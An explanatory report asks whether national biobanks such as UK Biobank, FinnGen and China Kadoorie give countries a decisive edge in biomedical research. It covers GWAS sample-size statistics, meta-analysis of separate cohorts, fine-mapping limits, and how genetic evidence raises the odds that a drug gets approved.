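# Do National Biobanks Give Countries a Decisive Advantage in Biomedical Research?

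## What national biobanks are and what a decisive advantage would be

A biobank is an organised store of biological samples, usually blood, linked to data about the people who gave them. A national biobank does this on the scale of a country. Britain's best-known one holds samples from half a million people, Estonia's covers about a fifth of the country's adults, and in Iceland more than half of all adults have given DNA to a single company. Medical researchers want collections this large because most diseases develop in only a small share of people in any one year, and a study often needs thousands of patients, and many more healthy people for comparison, to distinguish a cause from chance. Governments have recently begun to ask whether a country that holds such a collection gains a decisive advantage in biomedical research over countries that do not.

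Some people who ask whether biobanks give countries an advantage are concerned about security. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* argues that China draws on open data from abroad while closing off its own. The commission, an advisory body created by the US Congress, predicts in its 2025 final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, that the field will belong to whoever holds the fullest, most accurate and best protected biological data. The Chinese government regards genetic data as a national strategic resource, according to Axios' *China makes genetic data a national resource*. In 2017 its science ministry called for a national centre to safeguard "national sovereignty over biological data", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*. In Britain the question is more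 often about money. Lord Patel, who helped set up UK Biobank, asked its chief executive "What benefit is it to UK plc?" at an April 2026 hearing for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS*.

### Cohorts, registries and the links between them

UK Biobank is a volunteer cohort, a group of people who agree to let researchers follow their health for years. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited half a million men and women aged 40 to 69, most of them healthy. Staff asked about their habits and family history, took measurements such as blood pressure and hearing, and collected samples, testing some immediately and freezing others. When participants later fell ill, researchers could look for early signs of disease in those participants' blood, taken while they were still well. Rory Collins, the chief executive, told the House of Lords that researchers can use proteins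 in the stored blood to identify people who will develop dementia ten years later.

A population registry is a continuous official record of one kind of information, such as births, diagnoses or prescriptions, for everyone in a country. People are included without volunteering or giving blood. Coverage is close to complete, but each entry contains little detail. A hospital registry will have the date of a heart attack but usually nothing about the patient's diet or DNA.

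Record linkage joins one person's entries across several databases, usually through a personal identity number. Cohorts depend on it because few volunteers would reliably report every visit to a doctor. UK Biobank could connect its participants to hospital and cancer records, but family doctors (GPs) treat most depression, dementia and asthma, and England had no central way to reach their records, although Scotland and Wales did. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported this gap when the government approved access that February. Collins told the Science and Technology Committee that GP records more than double the number of cases of such diseases that researchers can study. The extra cases are among participants who had already joined and given blood samples.

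Genotyping and genome sequencing are two ways of reading DNA. The human genome is about three billion chemical letters long, and any two people share nearly all of them. A place where people differ is called a genetic variant. Genotyping checks a fixed list of known variants, typically several hundred thousand, and software then infers many others from the patterns in which variants are inherited together. Whole-genome sequencing reads almost the entire genome. It costs more, but it also finds rare, previously uncatalogued variants. The dominant machines, from the American company Illumina, read DNA in short fragments. Collins told the committee that longer reads from the British company Oxford Nanopore help to find insertions, deletions and repeated stretches that the short fragments miss.

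Besides reading the DNA in a blood sample, laboratories measure its proteins and its metabolites, the small molecules that the body's chemical reactions produce. UK Biobank has metabolite data on half a million volunteers and aims to measure up to 5,400 proteins in each of 600,000 samples.

### The main collections

The collections that governments cite most often are quite different from one another. In the table below, the figures for Our Future Health, a newer British cohort, come from evidence its chief executive, Raghib Ali, gave to the Lords. The figures for China Kadoorie Biobank and the American All of Us programme come from *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), a comparison of large health datasets by Yves Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven.

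| Collection | Start | People | Contents | Run by | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 2003; recruited 2006–2010 | 500,000 | Samples, genomes, proteins, body scans of 100,000 people, health records | Independent charity | Approved academic and company researchers worldwide; reopening in stages in late 2026 |
| Our Future Health (UK) | Recruiting since October 2022 | Over 2.75 million joined by April 2026, over 1.6 million with blood samples; target 5 million | Questionnaires, samples, health records | Public-private partnership | Approved academic, health service and company researchers |
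| deCODE (Iceland) | 1996 | Over 160,000 | Genomes, medical data, family trees | Subsidiary of the American drug company Amgen | Its own scientists; outsiders through collaboration |
| Estonian Biobank | 2000 | Over 210,000 | Samples, genotypes, health records | University of Tartu | Approved researchers |
| FinnGen (Finland) | 2017 | About 500,000 | Genotypes, registry records | Finnish biobanks, universities and drug companies | Partners first, then approved outsiders |
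| Danish registries | Identity number since 1968 | Everyone, about 6 million | Births, deaths, diagnoses, prescriptions and more; no samples | State agencies | Approved researchers, mostly through Danish institutions |
| Swedish registries | Identity number since 1947 | Everyone, over 10 million | Much as in Denmark | State agencies | Approved researchers, mostly through Swedish institutions |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | Recruited 2004–2008 | Over 512,000 | Samples, questionnaires, genotypes, health follow-up | University of Oxford, Peking University, Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | Approved researchers; genotypes only through collaboration |
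| China National GeneBank | 2016 | No single headcount | Samples and sequences from people and other species | BGI, a Chinese genomics company | Varies by dataset; human data under state rules |
| China National Center for Bioinformation | 2019 | No single headcount | Sequence files that laboratories deposit | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Varies by dataset; human data under state rules |
| All of Us (US) | National enrolment since 2018 | Target of at least 1 million | Surveys, samples, genomes, health records | National Institutes of Health | Approved researchers |

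Ranking the rows by headcount would mean little because they describe different kinds of resources. The Nordic registries cover whole populations but hold no blood samples. The two Chinese state repositories are archives where laboratories deposit the output of many separate studies, and a large archive does not necessarily let researchers follow one person from a blood test to a diagnosis.

A "national" biobank is also not necessarily owned by the government or run from within the country. The minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that UK Biobank is a charity "independent of Government" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). It began with public money, though, and lists the Medical Research Council, the Department of Health and the Scottish Government among its founders, alongside the medical charity Wellcome. Iceland's collection belongs to a foreign company. According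 to Moreau, China Kadoorie Biobank operates from Oxford for researchers outside China and Hong Kong.

### Four meanings of "centralised"

People who want their country to build a national biobank usually say that the data should be centralised. This can mean having one collection of samples, one legal owner, one computing platform, or one identity number that links separate files. These do different things, and a country can have any of them without the others.

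Scientists can apply a new laboratory technique to every participant in a single collection of samples at once and compare the results. About a dozen companies first paid to measure roughly 3,000 proteins in 50,000 UK Biobank participants, and found the data useful enough that they are now paying, together with the government, to cover the whole cohort. A project to profile immune cells in 80,000 of the samples began in the same way in October 2026, with help from a £1.57 million government grant, according to pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (2026). Samples are also the easiest part of a biobank to withhold, because they have to be physically taken out of the freezer, whereas anyone with access to a data file may be able to copy it.

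Having a single legal owner for health data mainly shortens the wait for access. English GP records are nearly centralised technically, since two software systems hold them all, but legal control is split among some 6,000 practices, each responsible for its own patients' data and wary of the liability. Ali described a similar problem with hospital data, where researchers may have to send the same application to 20 regional bodies. Collins wants one body to take over legal control of the GP records, which would change who can approve access but not where the data are held.

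A shared computing platform gives the holder control over how data are used, though it adds no participants or diagnoses. UK Biobank (2026) reports that from 2012 it let approved researchers download copies of the data, and that from mid-2024 it required them, with few exceptions, to work on a cloud platform instead. The software company DNAnexus built that platform on Amazon's cloud, according to UK Biobank's procurement notice *Airlock Software for Research Analysis Platform* (2025), so the charity that holds the data relies on American firms for its platform. The holder can also switch a platform off, as UK Biobank did in April 2026 after someone offered participants' data for sale. A platform can also give researchers a single point of access to data held in many places. Ali asked the Lords for such an access point and added that the datasets need not sit "in a single data lake". The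 American commission's proposed Web of Biological Data would work similarly.

In Denmark and Sweden, separate agencies keep separate files, but each person's identity number links them, so a birth record can be joined to a prescription forty years later. The advantage is coverage, which extends to people who would never answer a letter from a biobank. This linkage depends on decades of routine administrative records, which a country starting today cannot buy.

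### Speed, capture and exclusion

A useful biobank gives its country a decisive advantage only if three conditions hold together. Discoveries must come faster with the collection than without it (speed), the gains must go to the country that holds it (capture), and rivals must be unable to obtain the data or replace them (exclusion). If only speed holds, the country has paid for a public good. Lord Drayson came close to this complaint when he pointed out to Collins that 23 countries fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, while one funds UK Biobank. With speed and capture but no exclusion, the country has a head start that lasts only until another country catches up. A collection that nobody can copy gives no research advantage if it does not speed up discovery.

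Judging whether biobanks speed up research requires a comparison. A discovery made with a biobank is weak evidence of an advantage if another team would have made it a year later with other data. Stronger evidence would be a finding that smaller studies had looked for and missed, or drug projects that reach patients sooner or more often when they start from biobank results. Ali told the Lords that, in a pilot for an oesophageal cancer trial, Our Future Health recruited thousands of people much faster, and with a higher response rate, than recruiters outside the cohort would have. This is relevant but modest evidence, since Ali gave no figures for the comparison and recruitment is an early step in a long process.

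The evidence for capture would be who owns the patents, where companies hire and run their trials, and whose patients get a new treatment first. It also needs a baseline, because a country can profit from discoveries made with other people's data. Collins told the Science and Technology Committee that researchers have based almost 1,000 patents on UK Biobank and that the charity keeps no claim on any of them, a choice its founders made to encourage use. Collins defended this by arguing that the resource increases the total benefit, so Britain gains more than it otherwise would even if others benefit too. That may well be right, but a decisive advantage would require Britain to gain more than its rivals.

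The gains may also go to companies rather than countries. Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson helped pay to sequence UK Biobank's genomes in return for nine months of exclusive access, according to *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* from UKRI, the British public research funder. Two of the four companies are American. The deal suggests that drug companies will pay for a short lead, but it doesn't show how much a country would gain from a permanent one.

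Exclusion fails if a rival can get the data or do without them. A rival may get them by applying for access, working with someone who has them, or stealing them. It may also be able to rely on summary statistics (the estimated effect and error of each variant in a study), which researchers routinely publish and which are enough for many purposes. Or it can build its own collection, as happened when Collins and colleagues set up the Kadoorie study in parallel with UK Biobank. Evidence for exclusion would be results that no other collection can reproduce, or a replacement time too long for a rival to catch up. Blood samples alone would not meet that standard, given that Our Future Health signed up 2.75 million people in about three and a half years. Long follow-up is more likely to meet it because nobody can now collect blood from 2006, although a newcomer can recover part of its participants'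 history by linking to good past medical records.

Even when the records stay in one country, the findings tend to spread to others. Collins told the Lords about an earlier study in China, which found much lower cholesterol than was normal in Britain and, with it, much less heart disease. That led British researchers and others to test whether lowering "normal" cholesterol would help. It did, and British patients now get treatment as a result.

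Officials and biobanks often use simpler measures, especially the number of papers. UK Biobank has produced nearly 20,000, about 5,000 of them in 2025. But Moreau searched the Web of Science, an index of scientific publications, and found over 16,000 papers under "UK Biobank" and over 500 under "Kadoorie". Both cohorts have about half a million people, recruited in the same decade, so size cannot explain the thirtyfold gap. Moreau's main suggestion is that Chinese restrictions on sharing genetic data keep outsiders away, and almost every Kadoorie paper seems to have a Chinese co-author. If that is correct, the count mostly reflects how many researchers have access to the data. It does not show which discoveries would have happened without the biobank, or whether the benefits stayed in Britain, since researchers in the United States and China also use UK Biobank heavily.

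Petabytes are a poor measure of a biobank's research value, because genome sequences and body scans take up far more disk space than a diagnosis, which is a short code and a date. Ali told the Lords that the GP records Our Future Health hopes to receive are small compared with its genetic data. Yet Collins says such records more than double the number of dementia, depression and asthma cases that researchers can study.

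## How large samples find genetic causes of disease

Most genetic variants that influence common diseases change a person's risk only slightly, so a study must be very large to distinguish their effects from chance. This is the main scientific argument for biobanks with hundreds of thousands of participants. Geneticists usually look for these variants with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests millions of variants, one by one, for a statistical link with a trait or disease.

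### From a blood sample to a suspected gene

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) begins with genotyping. UK Biobank's chip reads about 850,000 variants directly, and software infers more than 90 million others, according to *UK Biobank* (2025), a review by Bešević, Said and colleagues of the biobank's use in drug discovery. People inherit one copy of most of the genome from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of any variant.

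Researchers then run a regression for each variant to estimate how much the trait changes, on average, with each extra copy of the variant. For a disease, they estimate the change in the odds of having it. The regression also adjusts for age, sex and ancestry. If researchers left out ancestry, a variant common in a poor region could appear to cause diseases that are common there because of poverty.

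Each regression produces an estimated effect, a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the variant had no effect. Researchers in many fields accept p-values below 0.05. In a million independent tests of variants with no effect, that threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists divide 0.05 by a million and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. They use a million even when they test many more variants, because neighbouring variants are so closely correlated that many of the tests are largely redundant.

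Researchers then check the findings in people who were not in the original study. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, found 12,111 variants linked to height in 5.4 million people, then checked them in 49,160 participants in the Estonian Biobank. That sample was far too small to confirm most of the variants individually, so they compared the variants' estimated effects in the two datasets. The correlation was 0.93 among variants common enough to compare, which is strong evidence that the list as a whole is sound.

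Finding the gene responsible is harder. People inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, so a variant that passes the threshold usually marks a region of the genome and may not itself do anything. Researchers use statistical methods called fine-mapping to estimate which variant in the region is the likely cause. They then have to work out which gene that variant affects, and up to 31% of the height variants lie more than 50,000 DNA letters from any gene. Yengo and colleagues describe this step as a key bottleneck for every GWAS. Adding volunteers helps with this step much less than with the earlier ones.

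### How many people a study needs

For a trait measured in standard deviations, the strength of the signal from one variant is approximately:

N × 2p(1 − p) × β²

N is the number of people in the study, p is the variant's frequency (the share of gene copies that carry it), and β is the change in the trait, in standard deviations, for each copy of the variant a person has. The term 2p(1 − p) measures how much people differ in the number of copies they have. It is close to zero for rare variants because almost nobody has them, so a regression can reveal little about their effects. Multiplying this term by β² gives the share of the trait's variation that the variant explains.

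A variant with a frequency of 0.3 might change adult height by 0.02 standard deviations per copy, a little over a millimetre. It would then explain 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.02², or 0.000168, of the variation in height, which is less than one five-thousandth. The 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold lies 5.45 standard errors from zero, and an 80% chance of passing it requires another 0.84. Squaring their sum gives the signal strength a study needs, about 39.6. Dividing this by 0.000168 gives a required sample of about 236,000 people.

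The chance of detecting this variant rises steeply with sample size. A study of 50,000 people would have a signal strength of 8.4 and about a 0.5% chance of detecting it. With 250,000 people the chance is about 85%, and with 500,000 it is close to certain. A country working alone with 50,000 volunteers would therefore probably never find this variant, rather than find it a year later than a large biobank would.

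The required sample quickly becomes impractically large as effects get smaller or variants get rarer. Halving the effect to 0.01 quadruples the sample, to about 940,000 people. If the effect stays at 0.02 but only one gene copy in a thousand carries the variant, the study needs about 50 million people. Researchers can therefore find rare variants only when the effects are large, or when they study a founder population in which the variant is more common.

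Diseases are harder to study than height because only the people who have the disease contribute much information. If 1% of a 500,000-person biobank has a disease, there are 5,000 cases and 495,000 people to compare them with, known as controls. Geneticists convert such lopsided numbers into an effective sample size, the size of an evenly split study with the same statistical power:

4 / (1/cases + 1/controls)

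The effective sample size here is about 19,800, so the half-million-person biobank is only as informative about this disease as a study of 9,900 patients and 9,900 healthy people. Recruiting more healthy volunteers would barely help, because even with unlimited controls the effective sample size could not exceed four times the number of cases, or 20,000. By the same approximation, the biobank would have an 80% chance of detecting a variant with a frequency of 0.3 that raised the odds of disease by about 15% per copy. If the variant raised the odds by only 5%, researchers would need about 40,000 cases for the same chance of detecting it, eight times as many as the biobank has.

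This is why UK Biobank's managers have put so much effort into getting GP records. If those records doubled the number of known cases to 10,000, the effective sample would nearly double too, to 39,200, without any new volunteers. For the same reason, researchers who specifically recruit patients can do better than a national biobank. *Integrative post-GWAS analysis prioritizes immune regulatory pathways and candidate effector signals* (2026), a study of the autoimmune disease lupus, combined results from FinnGen with those from an earlier case-control study. FinnGen contributed 1,198 patients and 338,286 controls, an effective sample of about 4,800. The earlier study had 7,219 patients and only 15,991 controls, but its effective sample was about 19,900, four times as large.

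### Why separate cohorts can nearly match a single one

Few countries have 40,000 genotyped patients with any one uncommon disease, but several countries together may. Each biobank can run its own GWAS and share only the summary statistics, so the countries don't have to put their records in one place. Researchers then combine these statistics in a meta-analysis, usually by averaging the estimates and weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard error, which gives more weight to the more precise estimates. *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders* (2025) used this method in a study of over a million people.

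Suppose five countries each have a cohort of 50,000 people and look for the height variant from the earlier example. In each cohort the standard error is about 0.0069, so the true effect of 0.02 is 2.9 standard errors from zero, short of the 5.45 needed. Averaging the five equally precise estimates divides the standard error by the square root of five, giving 0.0031, the same as for a single cohort of 250,000 people. The combined estimate has an 85% chance of detecting the variant, which each country would almost certainly miss alone.

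Lin and Zeng (2010), in *Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies*, proved in general that combining summary results is as statistically efficient as analysing all the individual records together, provided that researchers do both properly and with the same modelling assumptions. They illustrated this with data from a Finnish and American study of type 2 diabetes. In a second paper, *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data* (2010), they set out the conditions more exactly. The variant must have the same effect in every cohort, but other quantities in the model, such as the average level of the trait, may differ between cohorts. Researchers must also analyse each cohort using maximum likelihood, a standard estimation method, and the result strictly applies only to large samples.

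Real cohorts meet these conditions imperfectly. If one country counts only hospital patients as asthmatic and another includes everyone with an inhaler, the same variant may seem to have different effects in each, and the average will describe neither group well. Some people may also be in two cohorts, which makes the combined result look more certain than it is. When studies report effects on different scales, researchers can instead weight each study by its effective sample size, as *Genome-wide association study of type 2 diabetes in Africa* did for its main analysis. Five cohorts of 50,000 are therefore usually somewhat less informative than one of 250,000, but the loss is small compared with the gain over a single cohort of 50,000.

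The largest test of pooling among biobanks is the Global Biobank Meta-analysis Initiative. In *Global Biobank Meta-analysis Initiative*, Zhou, Kanai and colleagues (2022) combined results from 24 biobanks with more than 2.2 million participants, covering 14 diseases and other health outcomes. They found 500 regions of the genome associated with these outcomes, of which 183 were new. An opinion piece with the same main title lists 15 countries whose biobanks had joined by April 2023, including China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Estonia and Finland.

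Pooling also makes it harder for a country to keep results from its rivals. The initiative publishes its summary statistics, so even a country that contributed nothing can use them. The lupus researchers took FinnGen's results from its public release and needed no new ethics approval because they never handled anyone's records. A government that wanted to keep rivals from learning which variants matter would have to stop its scientists from publishing such results. It would then probably lose access to consortia that could make its sample several times larger.

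### What the height study shows about diminishing returns

Height is easy to measure and highly heritable, so geneticists have used it to study what happens as samples get very large. Yengo and colleagues pooled 281 studies, then compared their results with those from subsets of their data and from three earlier GWASs. The first six rows below cover people of European ancestry, and the last covers all participants. The yield per 10,000 people is calculated from their figures.

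| People | Variants found | Variants per 10,000 people | Share of genome in associated regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 18 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 26 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 40 | 5.8% |
| 1.63 million | 4,867 | 30 | 9.7% |
| 2.50 million | 7,020 | 28 | 13.6% |
| 4.08 million | 9,863 | 24 | 18.4% |
| 5.31 million | 12,111 | 23 | 21.6% |

The number of variants found kept growing, although the number found per person peaked at around 700,000 people and has since fallen by about 40%. The usefulness of the extra variants levelled off much sooner. Increasing the sample from 2.5 to 4.1 million people of European ancestry raised the number of variants by 40% but improved the accuracy of height predictions by less than 2.7 percentage points. Many of the new variants were close to ones already known.

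The returns diminished even earlier for understanding biology. About 250,000 people were enough to identify the broad biological pathways involved in height, and larger samples identified the same ones. The number of extra associations near genes known to cause skeletal growth disorders stopped rising at around 1.5 million people. Results from another method of finding likely genes, which uses data on gene activity in different tissues, levelled off only above 4 million, though Yengo and colleagues attribute this partly to limits in the tissue data. A company looking for a drug target needs to know the gene and the pathway, so it may gain little from the last few million participants.

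Adding people of different ancestries was more useful than adding more people of similar ancestry. When Yengo and colleagues included about a million people of other ancestries, the accuracy of predictions across ancestry groups rose by more than 3.4 percentage points. Even so, the 12,111 variants explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only about 10% among people of mainly African ancestry. The same regions of the genome seem to matter in both groups, but the variants differ in how common they are and in which nearby variants are inherited with them. A country that already has half a million volunteers of similar descent would probably learn more by cooperating with a country that has a genetically different population than by recruiting another half a million of its own people.

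Height may also be an unusually easy case. Yengo and colleagues estimate that a map as complete as theirs for height would require about 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index. These figures are rough because they scale up earlier predictions that proved too low for height. But even if they are several times too high, no national biobank is close to the sample sizes needed.

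National biobanks supplied less than half of the height data. About 2.5 million of the 4.1 million participants of European ancestry were customers of 23andMe, an American company that sells DNA tests to the public. But the pooled study still needed at least one large collection whose individual records researchers could open. To decide which neighbouring signals were truly separate, the researchers had to know how variants are correlated, and they used the genomes of about 350,000 UK Biobank participants to find out.

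### What pooled results cannot answer

Fine-mapping is the task for which summary statistics are most often inadequate. In *Meta-analysis fine-mapping is often miscalibrated at single-variant resolution*, Kanai, Elzur and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of ten cohorts of 10,000 people each, choosing the causal variants themselves so they could check the software's results. Among variants given more than a 90% probability of being causal, about 2% would have been non-causal if the probabilities were accurate. Up to 37% were non-causal when the cohorts had used different genotyping chips and different reference data for inferring missing variants.

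Pooling studies can mislead fine-mapping software, which estimates how likely each variant in a region is to be the cause of a signal. The COVID-19 Host Genetics Initiative, an international consortium that pools studies of why some people become severely ill with COVID-19, found a strong signal near *TYK2*, a gene involved in immunity. A variant in that region already known to weaken the gene was an obvious candidate. But it was missing from two more cohorts than the region's top-ranked variant, and with less data it fell short of the significance threshold. The software then gave it a probability of less than one in a thousand of being the cause. The consortium had anticipated such errors and left fine-mapping out of its main paper.

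Kanai and colleagues tested the 14 meta-analyses from the Global Biobank Meta-analysis Initiative for such inconsistencies and found that 67% of the associated regions looked suspicious. The data may point to the wrong variant within each of these regions, even if the association itself is real. Newer software may reduce the problem. *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) presents a method for studies in which some cohorts lack some variants.

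A single large biobank mostly avoids these errors because it genotypes and processes everyone's samples in the same way. *Nuclear genetic control of mtDNA copy number and heteroplasmy in humans* makes this argument for its own fine-mapping, which combined results across ancestry groups within UK Biobank. Researchers can also limit these errors without owning such a biobank. Kanai and colleagues point to the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, which studied schizophrenia in 69,369 patients and 236,642 controls. Although many separate groups had collected the data, the consortium's members had access to individual genotypes for most of these people and could process them uniformly.

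Summary statistics are also limited to the analyses that the original researchers ran. Someone who downloads the results of a diabetes GWAS can't check whether a variant matters more in women, exclude people who were already taking a drug, or see whether carriers later developed kidney disease. *META-GSA*, a paper on combining genetic studies, lists analysing subsets of participants and using one statistical model throughout among the advantages of individual records. Partners in a consortium can instead use federated analysis, in which each data holder runs the new analysis and returns only the results. This works well for a question agreed in advance but is slow for exploratory research, in which each answer suggests another question. It also requires every partner to have measured the same things.

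### What sequencing, scans and proteins added to UK Biobank

If the list of associated regions is easy to share, a biobank's more lasting advantage may come from measuring many things in the same people. UK Biobank has done more of this than most biobanks, and its whole-genome sequences are the best documented example. In *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025) found about 1.5 billion variants, almost 19 times as many as genotyping and inference had provided for the same cohort.

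Sequencing increased the number of disease findings much less. Carss and colleagues tested 763 diseases and 71 measurements in participants of European ancestry and found 33,123 associations, of which 3,991 (12%) were absent from the genotyping data. The share of associations that were new was 86% among the rarest variants, those with a frequency below one in 10,000, but only 2% among variants with a frequency above 10%. For common variants, then, a country with cheap genotyping chips would have found nearly everything that sequencing found. Sequencing did help with fine-mapping by identifying a variant more strongly linked to the disease in about a tenth of the regions already known from genotyping.

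Whole-genome sequencing added even less to what researchers already knew about genes themselves. Backman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants*, had reported on the exome, the 2–3% of the genome that contains the instructions for proteins. They all worked at the American drug company Regeneron. Carss and colleagues compared exome and whole-genome data for the same 460,552 people, grouping the rare variants in each gene and testing them together. They found 1,359 links between a gene and a trait, of which 87% appeared in both datasets, 8% only in the whole genomes and 5% only in the exomes.

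Whole genomes have a clearer advantage for structural variants, in which 50 or more DNA letters are missing, added or repeated. For example, Carss and colleagues found 163 people with structural variants that disrupt *PCSK9*, a gene that influences how quickly the liver clears cholesterol from the blood. The 111 people with the most common variant had much lower levels of harmful cholesterol, by 1.22 standard deviations. Studying such people can suggest what may happen when a drug blocks the protein that *PCSK9* encodes, but only a very large cohort includes enough of them.

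The sequencing results also show the limits of one country's population. About 93.5% of the participants had European ancestry, but 126 associations were strongest in one of the other groups, despite their small numbers. A variant of the gene *G6PD* that causes a form of anaemia and protects against severe malaria has a frequency of 14.7% in participants of African ancestry and 0.005% in those of European ancestry. By the formula above, researchers would need about 2,500 times as many Europeans to detect the same effect. A modest study in West Africa would be a cheaper way to detect it than expanding a mostly European biobank.

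Scans and protein measurements are valuable because they provide a value for everyone measured. Only 1% of participants may have a particular disease, but everyone with a brain scan has a brain volume and everyone with a protein test has a protein level. With the first batch of protein data, which Bešević and colleagues put at about 54,000 people, a GWAS has an 80% chance of detecting a variant with a frequency of 0.3 that changes a protein's level by about 0.04 standard deviations. Once the data cover all half a million participants, it will be able to detect effects a third as large. Protein levels can also help with the bottleneck of finding the gene. If a variant changes both the level of one protein and the risk of a disease, the gene for that protein is a natural candidate, although the variant may affect the two separately.

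The imaging project covers the brain, heart and body. UK Biobank aims to scan up to 60,000 participants a second time, which should help researchers tell whether a change in an organ came before or after a disease. Automated software turns the scans into standard measurements, such as the volume of a brain region, so researchers without imaging expertise can use them. Another 100,000-person project recorded a week of movement and sleep with wrist-worn sensors. A rival could buy the same scanners and sensors, but it would also have to persuade tens of thousands of people who had already given blood and access to their records to come back twice.

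Papers on UK Biobank's 2026 publication list illustrate how researchers use these layers. Atanur and colleagues mapped structural variants in 467,152 genomes and tested them for links to a wide range of traits. Rivier and colleagues combined several kinds of molecular data and found evidence that the protein cathepsin B protects the brain's white matter. Xue and colleagues identified four regions of the genome linked to hospitalisation for influenza and compared them with those for COVID-19, finding some overlap. Garcia and colleagues found that people with one disabled copy of the gene *LTBP2* have a higher risk of glaucoma. Other papers cast doubt on proposed genetic causes, which can keep a company from pursuing a poor drug target. Delplanque and colleagues, for example, challenged earlier claims that defects in the gene *NCOA1* are enough to cause obesity.

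Most of these biological findings are still a long way from a treatment. Bešević and colleagues, several of whom work for UK Biobank, expect its data to speed up drug development considerably over the next few years, but they acknowledge that the sequencing and protein data are too recent for the effect to be visible yet.

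## How genetic findings change the odds of drug development

About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. Biobanks could speed up medicine by helping companies avoid some of these failures, even if each successful drug took as long to develop as before. Several studies have found that a drug is two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. However, much of that evidence is public, and the best-known drugs based on genetic findings did not originate in a national biobank.

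### From a variant to a medicine

A GWAS points to a region of the genome, but a drug needs a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that it acts on. Researchers have to find out which gene the associated variant affects, and whether raising or lowering that gene's activity would help patients. They then develop a drug that changes the protein's activity and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials mainly check safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III trials test it in larger groups before regulators decide whether to approve it.

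Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026). Trials take up much of that time, with a median of eight years from first trial to first approval in *Timelines of translational science*. The wait is longer when measured from the genetic discovery. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) cites averages of 13 years from discovery to first trial and 21 years to approval for programmes that began with genetic evidence.

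Population data help with some steps much more than others:

| Step | What population data can add |
|---|---|
| Linking a variant to a disease | Most of the evidence |
| Finding the gene and the right direction of effect | People with rare variants that disable the gene; protein measurements |
| Making the drug | Almost nothing |
| Laboratory tests and phase I | Early warning of side effects |
| Phases II and III | Better odds that the drug works; sometimes faster recruitment |
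| Finding a second use for an existing drug | Candidate diseases, for a drug that has already passed early safety tests |

For most of these steps, genetic findings improve the chance of success rather than shorten the wait. About half of failed drugs fail because they don't work and about a quarter because they aren't safe, and genetics can help with both. Works in Progress' *Nature's drug database*, an essay by a geneticist at Regeneron, describes a weight-loss drug that blocked the enzyme DGAT1. Researchers stopped the trials in 2011 because many volunteers had severe diarrhoea and vomiting. Meanwhile, doctors in Boston were treating two siblings with the same symptoms, and genetic tests showed that both had been born without working DGAT1. If the companies had known about such families, they might never have started the trials.

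*Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that genetic warnings of side effects are fairly general. A side effect was twice as likely to occur with a drug if genetic evidence linked the drug's target to a similar trait.

### How often genetically supported drugs succeed

A drug has genetic support when human genetic evidence suggests that its target affects the disease the drug is meant to treat. To measure how much this support matters, Minikel and colleagues took drug programmes added since 2000 to Pharmaprojects, a commercial database, and grouped them into 29,476 target–indication pairs, each combining one gene with one disease (the indication). If five companies had aimed at the same protein to treat asthma, their programmes counted as one pair, recorded at the furthest stage any of them had reached.

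The researchers separately collected 81,939 links between genes and traits. Most came from GWASs, including ones that used UK Biobank and FinnGen. Others came from OMIM, a catalogue of Mendelian diseases, which are caused by variants in a single gene. A disease rarely has the same name in a drug programme and a genetic link, so the researchers scored the similarity of the two terms from 0 to 1. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the gene matched and the disease terms scored at least 0.8, which was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%.

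Relative success is the share of supported pairs that went from phase I to approval, divided by the same share for unsupported pairs. It was 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.0. Genetic support made little difference in phase I, which mainly tests a drug's safety, and much more in phases II and III, which test whether it works. One would expect this pattern if the genetics identified causes of disease.

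The benefit varied by disease area. Relative success was above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, and above 2 in 11 of the 17 areas. For skin, eye, and muscle and bone diseases, the data were compatible with no benefit. Minikel and colleagues suspect that genetics is most useful for drugs that change the course of a disease, and less useful for drugs that relieve symptoms such as pain, which have many causes. They couldn't test this directly because no database sorts enough drugs into these two groups. But consistent with their idea, relative success was lower in areas where the typical target had approved drugs for many different diseases, as the targets of painkillers do.

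Relative success was also higher when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible. It was 3.7 for evidence from OMIM, where the gene is usually known, and for GWAS evidence it rose with the score that software gave to the most likely gene in the region. The size of the variant's effect made no clear difference, probably because a variant may alter a gene's activity only slightly while a drug can block the protein almost completely. For example, common variants near the gene for the target of statins have small effects on cholesterol, but statins have large ones.

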